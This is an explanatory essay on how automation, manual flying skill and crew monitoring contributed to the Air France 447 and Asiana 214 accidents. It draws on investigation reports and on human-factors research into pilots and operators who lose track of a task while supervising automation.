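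Researchers have watched experienced pilots miss mode changes in simulators. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, draws on a 2007 study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, with several events designed to challenge their understanding of the automation. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and tested their mental models of the system.

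The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the system made by itself. Björklund and colleagues had similarly found in 2006 that crews kept track of the autopilot in a variety of ways and relied little on the mode display.

Monitoring speed and altitude usually makes sense because they show whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot wants, whichever mode is active. But they reveal a wrong mode only after it has begun to affect the flight. For more than half a minute after the change to HOLD, Asiana 214 was still above its target speed, and only the mode display could have shown the pilots directly that the automation would not stop the speed from falling too far.

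Mumaw and Billman point out that a person can look straight at an indication without understanding it, and can also know something without having looked at it. Eye tracking may therefore overestimate or underestimate a pilot's awareness. It could show that a pilot looked at the word HOLD, but not whether the pilot knew what it meant for the speed.

The name HOLD is part of the difficulty, because a pilot could easily take it to mean holding the selected speed. It describes what happens to the thrust levers, but the pilots needed to know what would happen to the speed. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* recommends better training and procedures for mode awareness in the near term. In the longer term, it recommends fewer and simpler modes, with better feedback when they change.

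The two crews needed different feedback. The Asiana pilots shared the false belief that the autothrottle was controlling speed. A plain message that it was not would have contradicted that belief directly, and they had more than a minute to notice it. The Air France pilots knew that the automation had stopped working but had no settled explanation for it. They needed to be told quickly what had failed and what pitch to hold, because within 18 seconds of the disconnection the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute.

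## Manual flying skill: lost, or never acquired

A pilot who knows what has failed and what pitch to hold also needs the skill to fly the aircraft by hand. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) cites both accidents as examples of inadequate manual flying "due to a lack of recent practice and training". Lack of recent practice and lack of training are different problems. A pilot who once had the skill may recover it by flying by hand more often, but that practice may not teach a pilot to handle a condition he or she never trained for.

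### What the Air France pilots had practised

The BEA found that neither copilot on flight 447 had trained at high altitude in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the simulator, the pilot monitoring in December 2008 and the pilot flying in February 2009, four months before the accident. But that exercise simulated a failure just after take-off, which had little in common with the failure on flight 447, which happened in cruise.

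A gap like this could easily persist through Air France's courses. The A320 courses the copilots took in 1998 and 2004 did not include unreliable airspeed, and their later A330 and A340 courses covered only the differences from aircraft they already flew.

The only stall exercises that the BEA lists for the copilots also come from those A320 courses. The copilots flew them at low altitude and expected the stall. By 2009, one copilot had done the exercises about ten years earlier and the other about five, so some of what they had learned may also have faded. The pilot flying had qualified on light aircraft in 2000 and gliders in 2001. Basic training normally includes stalls, so he had probably learned to recover by lowering the nose, but in a small aircraft, where a stall feels very different.

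The captain had more relevant training, but it was old. His Airbus A300 course in 1990 included a stall at 33,000 feet, and a simulator session in 1997 combined unreliable airspeed with a study of flight at 35,000 feet. If he had forgotten that training, he is the pilot on flight 447 most likely to have lost a skill he once had. However, he was on his rest break when the autopilot disconnected.

| Pilot | Total hours | Hours on type | Hours in previous six months | Landings in previous six months | Landings in previous 30 days |
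| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captain | 10,988 | 1,747 | 346 | 18 | 3 |
| Left-seat copilot, monitoring | 6,547 | 4,479 | 204 | 9 | 2 |
| Right-seat copilot, flying | 2,936 | 807 | 368 | 16 | 1 |

The pilot flying had the least experience of the three pilots, but had flown the most in the previous six months. Even so, he had landed only once for every 23 hours in the air. The pilot monitoring also had a job at the airline's operations centre. Before this trip he had not landed an A330 since 9 March, and he flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification current.

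The number of landings a pilot has made is a poor measure of the practice these pilots needed. Crews normally cruise on autopilot, so even a pilot who landed every day could have almost no experience of hand-flying at 35,000 feet.

Hand-flying near the ground is also a poor substitute, because the same change in pitch has a much larger effect at cruising speed. An aircraft's rate of climb is its speed multiplied by the sine of its climb angle, which for small angles is almost the same as the tangent used earlier for flight 214's descent. At an approach speed of 137 knots, one degree of climb is worth

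137 × 101.3 × tan 1° ≈ 240 feet per minute

At 461 knots, the true airspeed of an aircraft at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, it is worth

461 × 101.3 × tan 1° ≈ 815 feet per minute

If a pilot steepens the flight path by eight degrees in cruise, the aircraft will climb at about 6,500 feet per minute until its speed drops, which is close to what flight 447 did. Pilots routinely hold the nose more than ten degrees up after take-off.

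The missing training cannot fully explain the loss of flight 447. The BEA compared 13 other incidents in which the crews all kept control, though few of them are likely to have practised this failure at high altitude. The lack of training probably raised the risk for every crew that lost its airspeed readings in cruise.

### Asiana's automation policy

Asiana wanted its pilots to make full use of automation and did not encourage them to fly by hand on passenger flights, according to the NTSB. Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy* reports that the airline's guidance allowed some manual flying, but that pilots almost always kept the autopilot and autothrottle on. The chief pilot told the NTSB hearing that pilots normally did not hand-fly an approach until below 1,000 feet. By then the aircraft was already at the right speed, with its landing gear and flaps set.

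At 137 knots on a 3-degree path, a 777 descends the last 1,000 feet in about 80 seconds. The pilot flying had made eight flights in the 777 with instructors before the accident. Even if he flew every approach himself and took over at 1,000 feet each time, he would have hand-flown the aircraft on approach for only about 11 minutes in total.

On flight 214, he also flew by hand for about 80 seconds, a normal length of time. But he took over in unusual conditions, at roughly 1,500 feet with the aircraft too high and too fast and the landing flaps only just selected.

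Lacagnina reports that the Asiana pilot had 9,684 flying hours, 3,729 of them as a captain. Asiana had hired him in 1994 with no flying experience, and he had flown the Boeing 737 and 747 before moving to the Airbus A320. The NTSB's slides on operational factors nevertheless describe him as "experienced" but lacking "critical flying skills".

Of three instructors who had flown with him in the 777, one thought he was above average, another said that nothing stood out, and the third criticised his preparation, briefings, monitoring and compliance with procedures. In Lacagnina's account, none of them singled out his hand-flying.

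There is fairly direct evidence that Asiana had not adequately trained the pilot flying Flight 214. The approach was his first visual approach without a glideslope in a real 777, and he told investigators that he found the prospect stressful. His simulator practice had not resembled the situation he faced, and he did not have to fly a visual approach during his supervised flights. The NTSB listed his inadequate training in planning and flying visual approaches among the accident's contributing factors.

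Planning such a descent takes mental arithmetic more than handling skill. Pilots commonly round the height lost on a 3-degree path to 300 feet per nautical mile, which puts an aircraft six miles from the runway at 1,800 feet. This aircraft was at 2,600. The pilots had their distance and altitude on their displays, but they reduced the descent rate at about that point. On an ordinary approach the glideslope makes this calculation unnecessary, so a pilot can fly accurately for years without practising it.

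Dunya News' *Pilot 'mismanagement' blamed in Asiana crash* reports that Bill English, who led the NTSB investigation, also suggested that the pilot's hand-flying was rusty, saying that "pilot skills degrade if not practiced". The evidence that his skills had faded is weaker, because nobody had measured how well he flew by hand earlier in his career.

### Would more hand-flying have helped?

The NTSB concluded that if the Asiana pilot had hand-flown the 777 more during training, he would "most likely" have used pitch trim better, noticed that the speed was falling and added power.

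On the 777, a pilot trims the aircraft to fly at a chosen speed without pushing or pulling on the control column. Flying slower than that takes a steady pull, as on most conventional aircraft. The pilot flying did not trim below 170 knots, so he must already have been pulling when the aircraft reached its target speed of 137 knots. If he had trimmed for that speed, he could have felt through the column that the aircraft was getting too slow.

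Of all the skills involved in the two accidents, trimming by hand looks most like one that a pilot once had and lost. The Asiana 214 pilot had flown the 737 and 747, which pilots trim by hand, and then spent about six years on the A320, which normally trims itself. But he may have carried over a habit that was correct on the Airbus, in which case the cause was practice on a different aircraft rather than a lack of practice.

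More hand-flying might have made him notice the speed and add power, depending on which systems he had practised without. If he had practised with the autopilot off but the autothrottle on, he would still have left the speed to the automation, and might have trusted it more. Practice with both off would have forced him to watch the speed and move the thrust levers himself. The NTSB asked Asiana to provide more manual flight in training and on passenger flights, but did not specify which systems the pilots should switch off.

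### What fades after years of automation

Manual flying takes both physical control and thought, and these may not fade at the same rate. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but they became much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of where they were and recognising abnormal situations.

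Airline pilots keep flying, but they leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied whether pilots could maintain their flying skills just by watching the automation. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. A second pilot did routine tasks on request but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

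All 16 pilots said they had practised extensively without an autopilot or flight director early in their training. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to maintain their skills, but only two also switched off the flight director.

The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study mostly retained their physical control of the aircraft. During the arrival, they strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with all the automation on, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues thought the extra speed errors might point to a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot was off. Flight 214 had the same combination of autothrottle without autopilot.

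The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and a missed approach without a significant error. Seven were wrong by two miles or more about where they had to abandon the approach. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they failed to check their charts and work out what had to happen next.

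One test resembled the failure on flight 447. The researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong and disabled the warning that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong and 15 identified the problem, but 15 followed the false speed until the stick shaker warned of a stall. Half the pilots set off the stick shaker no more than twice, and the others set it off between 4 and 13 times.

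In response to the first warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, whereas Flight 447's pilot flying raised it. The 747 pilots' response suggests that the basic reaction to an approaching stall can survive years of automated flying, although they had on average six times his experience and a warning they could feel in their hands. Their difficulty resolving the failure fits Casner's broader finding that thinking skills are more fragile.

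Casner and colleagues attributed the weaker skills to forgetting, but they tested each pilot only once and relied on the pilots' accounts of their early training to infer that they had once been better. This inference is reasonable for navigation, because all 16 pilots reported considerable training in it and none still practised it. It is less certain for instrument failures, because three pilots did not report considerable early training in puzzling instrument readings, and the pilots who still practised them at their airline did no better than the rest. The researchers suggested that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The pilot flying on Flight 447 seems to have been trained this way, since his recent exercise was at low altitude.

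About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with the automation on and about 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also set off the stick shaker more often. The correlation was 0.76 (1 would be a perfect match), but with only 16 pilots the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight lose their skills faster. Another possibility is that pilots who find such problems difficult are less inclined to think about the flight.

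Their reassuring result about physical control depends on pilots having learned the skill well to begin with. They warned that it might not hold if airlines reduced basic training in hand-flying, a concern much like Bainbridge's about later generations of operators.

### Flying hours and recent practice

The evidence that pilots with more flying experience, or even more hand-flying experience, have better manual skills is surprisingly weak. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline; he and colleagues also published the work as a journal article in 2010. The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 flying hours, but total hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of how well they flew.

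Right after passing their annual proficiency check, the pilots flew a demanding instrument approach in a simulator with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. At the end they could not see the runway and had to go around. An examiner rated 22 percent of the pilots as tolerable but weak, and 77 percent said that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their own skills worse.

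Ebbatson then compared pilots, adjusting for total flying hours. Those who had spent more of their careers on older aircraft with little automation made somewhat smoother control inputs, mainly during the go-around, but did not follow the intended path or speed more accurately. This counts against the idea that hand-flying experience protects an older generation's manual skill for life.

Recent practice mattered more. Ebbatson asked the pilots how many approaches they had flown in the past month with the autopilot off from about the start of the final descent, and the average was three. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches had less variation in speed. The correlation was −0.44, which means recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on this measure.

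Ebbatson used 74 measures across the three parts of the flight, so about four significant results should appear by chance. He found 12 for recent practice, all linking it to better flying, but only 6 for career experience on older aircraft. The measures overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that recent practice has a real effect and that the apparent effect of career experience may be due to chance.

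It is harder to tell whether practice caused the better flying, because pilots partly choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who already fly well by hand may switch it off more often.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) largely avoided this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline, who flew either the short-haul A320 or the long-haul A340. Each flew a ten-minute simulator approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without an autopilot or flight director.

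| Group | Average total hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots had more flying hours than short-haul pilots of the same rank but followed the approach path less accurately. A pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured, including total hours, hours on the aircraft type and time since flight school.

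The two groups also flew different aircraft, as Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge in their later analysis of the same pilots. Airbus designed the A320 and A340 to handle alike, and the researchers assumed that pilots could fly both with similar precision. If the A340 is harder to fly accurately, the study overstates the effect of practice.

In the later analysis, pilots who mostly corrected pitch and roll separately stayed closer to the intended path than those who often moved the side-stick to correct both at once. Instructors recommend separate corrections on these aircraft because combined inputs increase the workload and can hide how the aircraft is responding to each. Flight 447's pilot flying made large inputs in both pitch and roll in the first seconds, though the roll controls were then much more sensitive than in the simulated approaches.

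Despite these results, experience may still matter a good deal for pilots with fewer than 2,000 or 3,000 hours. Among long-haul pilots, hours beyond that level matter less than daily practice, according to a passage from Haslbeck and Hoermann's work quoted by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Flight 447's pilot flying was close to that level in total hours but well below it on the A330, and flight 214's was still new to the 777.

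The evidence on recent practice fits Asiana 214 better than Air France 447. Asiana's pilots normally switched off the autopilot only below 1,000 feet, so they would probably have scored zero on Ebbatson's count of manual approaches. The skill most closely linked to that count was airspeed control, which also failed on flight 214, although Ebbatson's pilots knew they had no autothrottle.

In the previous 30 days, one of Flight 447's copilots had made one landing and the other had made two, which is not unusual for long-haul pilots. More landings might have helped them control the aircraft more smoothly. But Ebbatson and Haslbeck tested approaches, not hand-flying in cruise, so their results cannot show whether a pilot well practiced in approaches would have handled the aircraft better at 35,000 feet.

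## Why the other pilots did not correct the error

Airlines put two pilots at the controls partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. On both flights, the pilot monitoring noticed that something was wrong. On flight 447 he told his colleague to descend, and on flight 214 he said "it's low", but neither remark led to the right correction in time.

### A relief captain nobody named

Flight 447 carried a third pilot so that the crew could rest in turn. Under Air France's rules, a relief pilot takes the captain's place while he rests, makes the operational decisions and follows any instructions the captain has left. The BEA found that the captain had chosen the pilot flying for this role, but only implicitly and before the other copilot was awake. The captain seems not to have thought about the choice until then. When all three were in the cockpit, he did not say who would be in charge.

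The captain also left no instructions for crossing the storm belt and never gave a clear answer when the pilot flying wanted to climb. Waiting until the aircraft was through the belt would have delayed the captain's rest by only about 15 minutes. But most of the airline's captains rested at the same point in the flight, and the investigators considered his choice understandable.

The two copilots probably knew which of them was relief captain, because the manual normally gave the role to the copilot flying from the right seat. But the pilot monitoring was senior to the pilot flying in almost every other way. He had made 39 trips to South America, compared with 16 for the captain and five for the pilot flying, and he held a management post at the airline's operations centre. He soon took the lead, adjusting the weather radar and proposing the turn at 2:08. After the autopilot disconnected,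 he was leading the crew, although nobody had transferred command to him.

A better handover probably would not have saved the flight. The BEA found no flaw in the handover that would have changed what followed if corrected, and it did not list the relief arrangement among the factors that explained the accident. It did think the arrangement had added to the stress of the pilot flying, because he had a captain's responsibilities without the information he felt he needed. Air France did not systematically train copilots to act as relief captain, and no regulation required teamwork training for a crew of two copilots. The arrangement may also have made it harder for either copilot to insist on anything, since the one with the formal role had less standing than the other.

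### What the pilot monitoring could see

The A330's two side-sticks are not linked, so when one pilot pulls his, the other does not move. The pilot monitoring could not easily see his colleague's inputs, and at night in cloud he could judge the aircraft's pitch only from the instruments. When the stall warning first sounded, briefly, he asked "What is that?" The BEA thought he probably considered the warning irrelevant, perhaps because he did not know how hard his colleague was pulling.

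The pilot flying had announced that he had the controls and was visibly trying to level the wings. This may have reassured the pilot monitoring, who turned to the failure messages, a task that is supposed to wait until the flight path is stable. He read them until about 20 seconds after the disconnection, then concentrated on the flight path for about 12 seconds. He told his colleague to go down without giving a target pitch or altitude, but the investigators judged his instructions sufficient for the short term.

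When the nose came down, he probably took it as a sign that his colleague would finish the correction. He went back to diagnosing the failure and then started calling the captain, about two seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Another look at the altimeter would have shown him that the aircraft was still climbing.

The pilot not flying briefly took control 92 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He moved the stick fully left twice, which did nothing to end the stall. The BEA could not explain why the pilot flying took control back without saying so, but saw it as a sign that the two were no longer dividing the work properly.

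Linked side-sticks might have shown the pilot monitoring on flight 447 that his colleague was pulling back, but similar feedback did not prevent the crash of flight 214. The 777's control columns are linked and its autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which sat at idle in plain view of all three pilots for more than a minute.

### The captain's return

The captain returned to flight 447's cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The nose was raised and thrust was high, which would normally suggest a climb or level flight, but the aircraft was falling fast. According to the BEA, he later seemed to rely on pitch and thrust to work out what the aircraft was doing, and these were poor guides in a deep stall.

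The captain needed to know about the climb and the lost airspeed, but the copilots did not understand what had happened and could not tell him. He would have had to question them to get the full story, but the urgency and the stress in the pilot monitoring's voice discouraged that.

The captain also had very little time. The investigators concluded that by about 18 seconds after he returned to the cockpit, only an exceptional crew might have recovered the aircraft.

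### An instructor on his first training flight

Flight 214's pilot monitoring knew the 777 well but had qualified as an instructor only on 12 June 2013, and this was his first flight in that role. According to the NTSB, his training had not included supervising a trainee on a passenger flight while an experienced instructor watched him. His simulator training had been "very structured", according to the NTSB slides, so he had little preparation for judging how far to let a real approach go wrong before stepping in.

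The Asiana instructor commented on the descent but left the trainee to work out what to do. When he said that the aircraft seemed a little high and then that it "should be a bit high", the trainee had to ask whether he meant too high. He later said "it's high" and "it's low" without asking for a particular descent rate or more thrust. The NTSB concluded that the trainee needed more active coaching and that the instructor did not intervene in time. It later asked Asiana to have experienced instructors observe new ones until they were proficient.

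The training flight also blurred the two pilots' roles. NTSB investigator William Bramble said the instructor started more actions than a pilot monitoring normally would, and the trainee was more deferential than usual for a pilot flying, Rosenkrans reports. Each believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around, possibly because Asiana's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority.

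This confusion was dangerous because they had so little time. If the instructor noticed the low speed when he said he did, he had only about seven seconds left to start a go-around that would probably have worked.

Although the observer in the third seat, a first officer, was junior to both captains, he reminded them of the controller's speed instruction about nine miles out and repeated it until the trainee acknowledged it. He told investigators that the captains had been slow to respond to his later calls about the sink rate. He also recalled noticing the low speed at around 200 feet, but nobody clearly mentioned speed until the instructor did at 90 feet.

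### Why the crew missed the falling speed

The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee took at least 24, according to Bramble. These figures are consistent with counting from when the aircraft slowed below its 137-knot target. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

Expectancy means that people look where they expect something to change, so pilots who trusted the autothrottle to hold the speed had little reason to keep checking the speed themselves. Reliance on automation is closely related. Bramble cited decades of research showing that people check automated values less often as they get busier with manual tasks, and said that practice and training do not easily fix this.

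The pilots were busy between about 700 and 500 feet, when they had to prompt the controller for a landing clearance, complete a checklist and slow the descent as they reached the glidepath.

Fatigue is a plausible cause but harder to prove. The aircraft hit the seawall at 3:28 a.m. Seoul time, when the pilots would normally have been asleep. Relief pilots had given them a break of about five hours during the flight, but the trainee had slept too little before it. Fatigue could have slowed all of their reactions. A false belief about the autothrottle explains why they followed the glidepath lights fairly closely while missing the speed, but fatigue does not.

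### Did Korean cockpit hierarchy cause the accident?

Some commentators blamed the Asiana crash on a Korean reluctance to challenge superiors. The writer Malcolm Gladwell had already argued that cultural norms in Korea discouraged people from directly questioning authority (National Geographic, 2013). By 1999, about 700 people had died in more than a dozen South Korean airliner accidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crash probe renews debate over culture in aviation*. The government then demanded reforms, including changes to cockpit culture, and no South Korean passenger jet had another fatal crash until flight 214.

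The best evidence for the claim comes from the trainee. Thomas reports that he told investigators that in Korean culture the person at "one step higher level" normally decides on a go-around, and that it is very hard for someone lower down even to think of it. According to the Associated Press (2013), he had also kept quiet about his fear of the visual approach because he did not want to fail the training flight and embarrass himself, though a trainee in any country might hide his doubts from an examiner. But he answered "yes" when asked whether Asiana encouraged junior pilots to speak up, and said he had often taken courses in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate and work as a team.

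Albright argues nearly the opposite, that the instructor and the observer deferred to the trainee because he was senior to them. The pilots' careers only partly support this.

| Pilot | Joined Asiana | Became a captain | Role on flight 214 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee | 1994 | 2005 | Pilot flying |
| Instructor | 1996 | 2001 | Pilot monitoring, in command |
| Observer | 2007 | Still a first officer | Third seat |

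The trainee had joined the airline two years before the instructor, but the instructor was older, had become a captain more than four years before the trainee, and was in command of the flight. The two captains called each other "sir" during the approach, so the word does not show who was deferring to whom.

The NTSB did not mention culture or hierarchy in its probable cause or contributing factors. It did cite nonstandard communication and the instructor's inadequate supervision, and Bramble said the trainee was deferential because this was a training flight. The lack of a finding on culture does not prove that it had no influence. Robert Francis, a former vice chairman of the board, saw signs of deference in the cockpit and wanted Korean pilot training to pay more attention to cultural issues. But he thought the cause was apparently that the pilots did not realise the approach was dangerous,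 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

Hierarchy could help explain why the trainee did not call for a go-around. It is a poor explanation for the instructor's delay, because he had seen that the speed was low and had the authority to order a go-around. It also fits badly with the fact that the most junior pilot repeatedly corrected two captains.

Other crews have made similar errors. In August 2013, five weeks after the Asiana accident, a UPS cargo aircraft crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama. The NTSB (2014) found that the captain descended through the minimum altitude for the approach and that the first officer did not make the required callouts as they neared and reached it.

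### How often monitoring fails

Missed callouts are also common on flights that end safely. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), a NASA report, Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 ordinary airline flights from the cockpit's spare seat. They recorded 899 deviations from procedure, about 15 per flight, and 391 of the 899 involved monitoring. Pilots made a callout late or not at all in 211 of those 391 cases, skipped a required check in 132, and were not watching the aircraft's state or position in 48.

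The crews caught only about 18 percent of the 899 deviations. This suggests that much of the cross-checking that procedures assume does not happen, and that crews seldom find out because the flight usually ends well. The catch rate for serious errors may be higher, because most of the deviations were minor and pilots may let a colleague's small lapse pass when they would challenge a dangerous one.

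Monitoring looks worse in accident records. US investigators reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew error and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of them (*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 Through 1990*, 1994). This sample overstates how often monitoring fails, because serious errors that a second pilot catches usually don't lead to accidents.

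### One pilot alone in cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency recently examined what an airliner would lose without a second pilot at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other rested, so long flights could carry fewer pilots. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations* (2025), a study commissioned by the agency and led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded that, with current cockpits, such flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

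The concerns included the loss of cross-checking, fatigue, toilet breaks and the possibility that a lone pilot might fall ill unnoticed. The resting pilot might also be groggy when woken for an emergency. Monitoring is therefore only part of the study's case for keeping the second pilot, and the study does not measure how many errors that pilot catches. It also failed to show that the two arrangements are equally safe, but did not measure how much more dangerous one of them is.

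Flight 447 is a useful test of the proposal because it had one more pilot at the controls than the proposal would require. The captain had been away for only about ten minutes, but the aircraft stalled before he got back. In a similar emergency, a lone pilot would have to get through the first minute and a half without help, then explain the situation to a colleague who might have just woken up.

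## How far being out of the loop explains the two accidents

Both crews performed badly when they had to take over from automation they had been supervising, but the supervising may not have been the cause. Crews on long flights almost always supervise an autopilot, so nearly any cruise emergency, well handled or not, begins with pilots who were out of the loop. To find out whether supervising makes people worse at taking over, researchers have to compare people who were supervising with people who did more of the work themselves.

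### Experiments on recovery after a failure

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris made this comparison in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey with or without an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice). The researchers varied how much of the work the program did. At the three highest levels, the program both decides and acts. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes these levels in the same terms.

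| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Recommends | Decides and acts |
| Consensual | Decides and acts | Agrees first |
| Monitored | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

The program then failed, and the volunteers had to decide alone. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They had taken in the basic information about as well but understood its meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that the volunteers had been processing information passively, reviewing someone else's decisions instead of making their own. The loss of understanding was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight deck automation,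 takes this as evidence that moderate automation can make up for the awareness lost under full automation.

Kaber and Endsley's follow-up, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), used a task with more time pressure. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, with ten different divisions of labour between person and computer. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation dropped out three times at random and left the student in manual control for a minute. While the automation was working, students did best if they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered better from failures if they had still been carrying out part of the task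 themselves. The computer's help in carrying out the task therefore improved performance most while it was working, but made it harder for people to take over when it stopped. An autopilot gives pilots this kind of help.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced people's awareness of the situation and made them worse at manual control when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

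A recent experiment gives an idea of how large the effect of being out of the loop is. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that were converging at the same altitude, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts by itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved.

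The students were more likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when they rated their trust in it higher than usual, and less likely when they rated themselves busier or more tired than usual. Complacency alone doesn't explain this pattern. Griffiths and colleagues also could not reproduce their group's earlier finding that linked higher trust to slower responses.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off applies to professionals in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it does, and also question how Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation in the experiments they combined. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the critics found no effect but did not properly test the claim. The effect is well supported for students doing unfamiliar laboratory tasks, but extending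 it to experienced crews is a reasonable guess with much less direct evidence.

In both Endsley and Kiris's experiment and the air traffic study, the main effect of supervising was to slow people down. This matches Asiana 214, where the crew had only a few seconds to spare and used them up. It doesn't fit the start of Air France 447's emergency well, because the pilot flying took the controls at once and almost immediately made a large input that was wrong.

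### What the Air France pilots did not know when they took over

The best argument for the out-of-the-loop explanation on flight 447 is that the pilots took over without information they needed, the pitch and thrust that had been keeping the aircraft level. The autopilot and autothrust had been managing both. A pilot who had been flying by hand would have known the pitch from the previous few minutes.

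The BEA simulation showed that the autopilot had been countering light disturbances from turbulence for about 15 seconds before it disconnected. A pilot flying by hand would have been making those corrections and would have had some feel for how large they needed to be. Instead, the pilot flying took over when the aircraft had too little thrust for level flight and a gust was pushing it into a roll.

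This argument can hold even though the Air France pilots were attentive. They had been discussing the weather and preparing for turbulence, so the decline in vigilance that laboratory studies find over a long, uneventful watch is a weak explanation for their failure. If they were out of the loop, they had lost touch with the handling of the aircraft while still thinking about the flight.

A more serious objection is that much of what confused the Air France crew would also have confused a pilot who had been flying by hand. He would have faced the same false speeds, incomplete failure messages, misleading flight director bars and intermittent stall warning. He also would not have known how an A330 behaves near a stall at high altitude, because he had never practised flying by hand in those conditions.

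Being out of the loop also explains less as the flight goes on. When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying had been controlling the aircraft by hand for 46 seconds, so he was in the loop in the sense that he was doing the task. He then held the nose up for most of the next three and a half minutes. His earlier supervising can explain these later inputs only if he started with a poor picture of the situation and never had the time or the information to correct it. The recordings are consistent with this, but they fit several other explanations equally well, including startle at the beginning and a mistaken belief about stall protection.

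### Crews with the same failure who kept control

Other crews lost their airspeed readings after hours of supervising the same automation. The BEA studied 13 earlier A330 and A340 flights: four each by Air France and Qatar Airways, two each by TAM and Air Caraïbes Atlantique, and one by Northwest. Conditions were very similar to those of flight 447, with all 13 aircraft in cloud between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, in turbulence and near strong storm activity. On one flight, an indicated speed remained invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, several times as long as on flight 447.

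None of these crews appears to have used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Of the four that did not identify the problem, two concluded that the angle-of-attack readings disagreed, and the other two thought the speeds were wrong but not "unreliable", the word in the procedure's title. After the autothrust disconnected, five crews left the thrust locked at its last value for more than a minute. Seven re-engaged an autopilot during the event, two of them while it was relying on two speeds that agreed but were both wrong.

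They survived mainly because they changed the flight path very little. The pilots flying gave priority to controlling the aircraft, and either kept the nose at about its cruise attitude or descended to gain some margin. Leaving the flight path alone is nearly enough in level cruise, because the aircraft keeps flying at much the same speed even when the crew can't read it. The probes then cleared, and every crew eventually got the autopilot and autothrust back.

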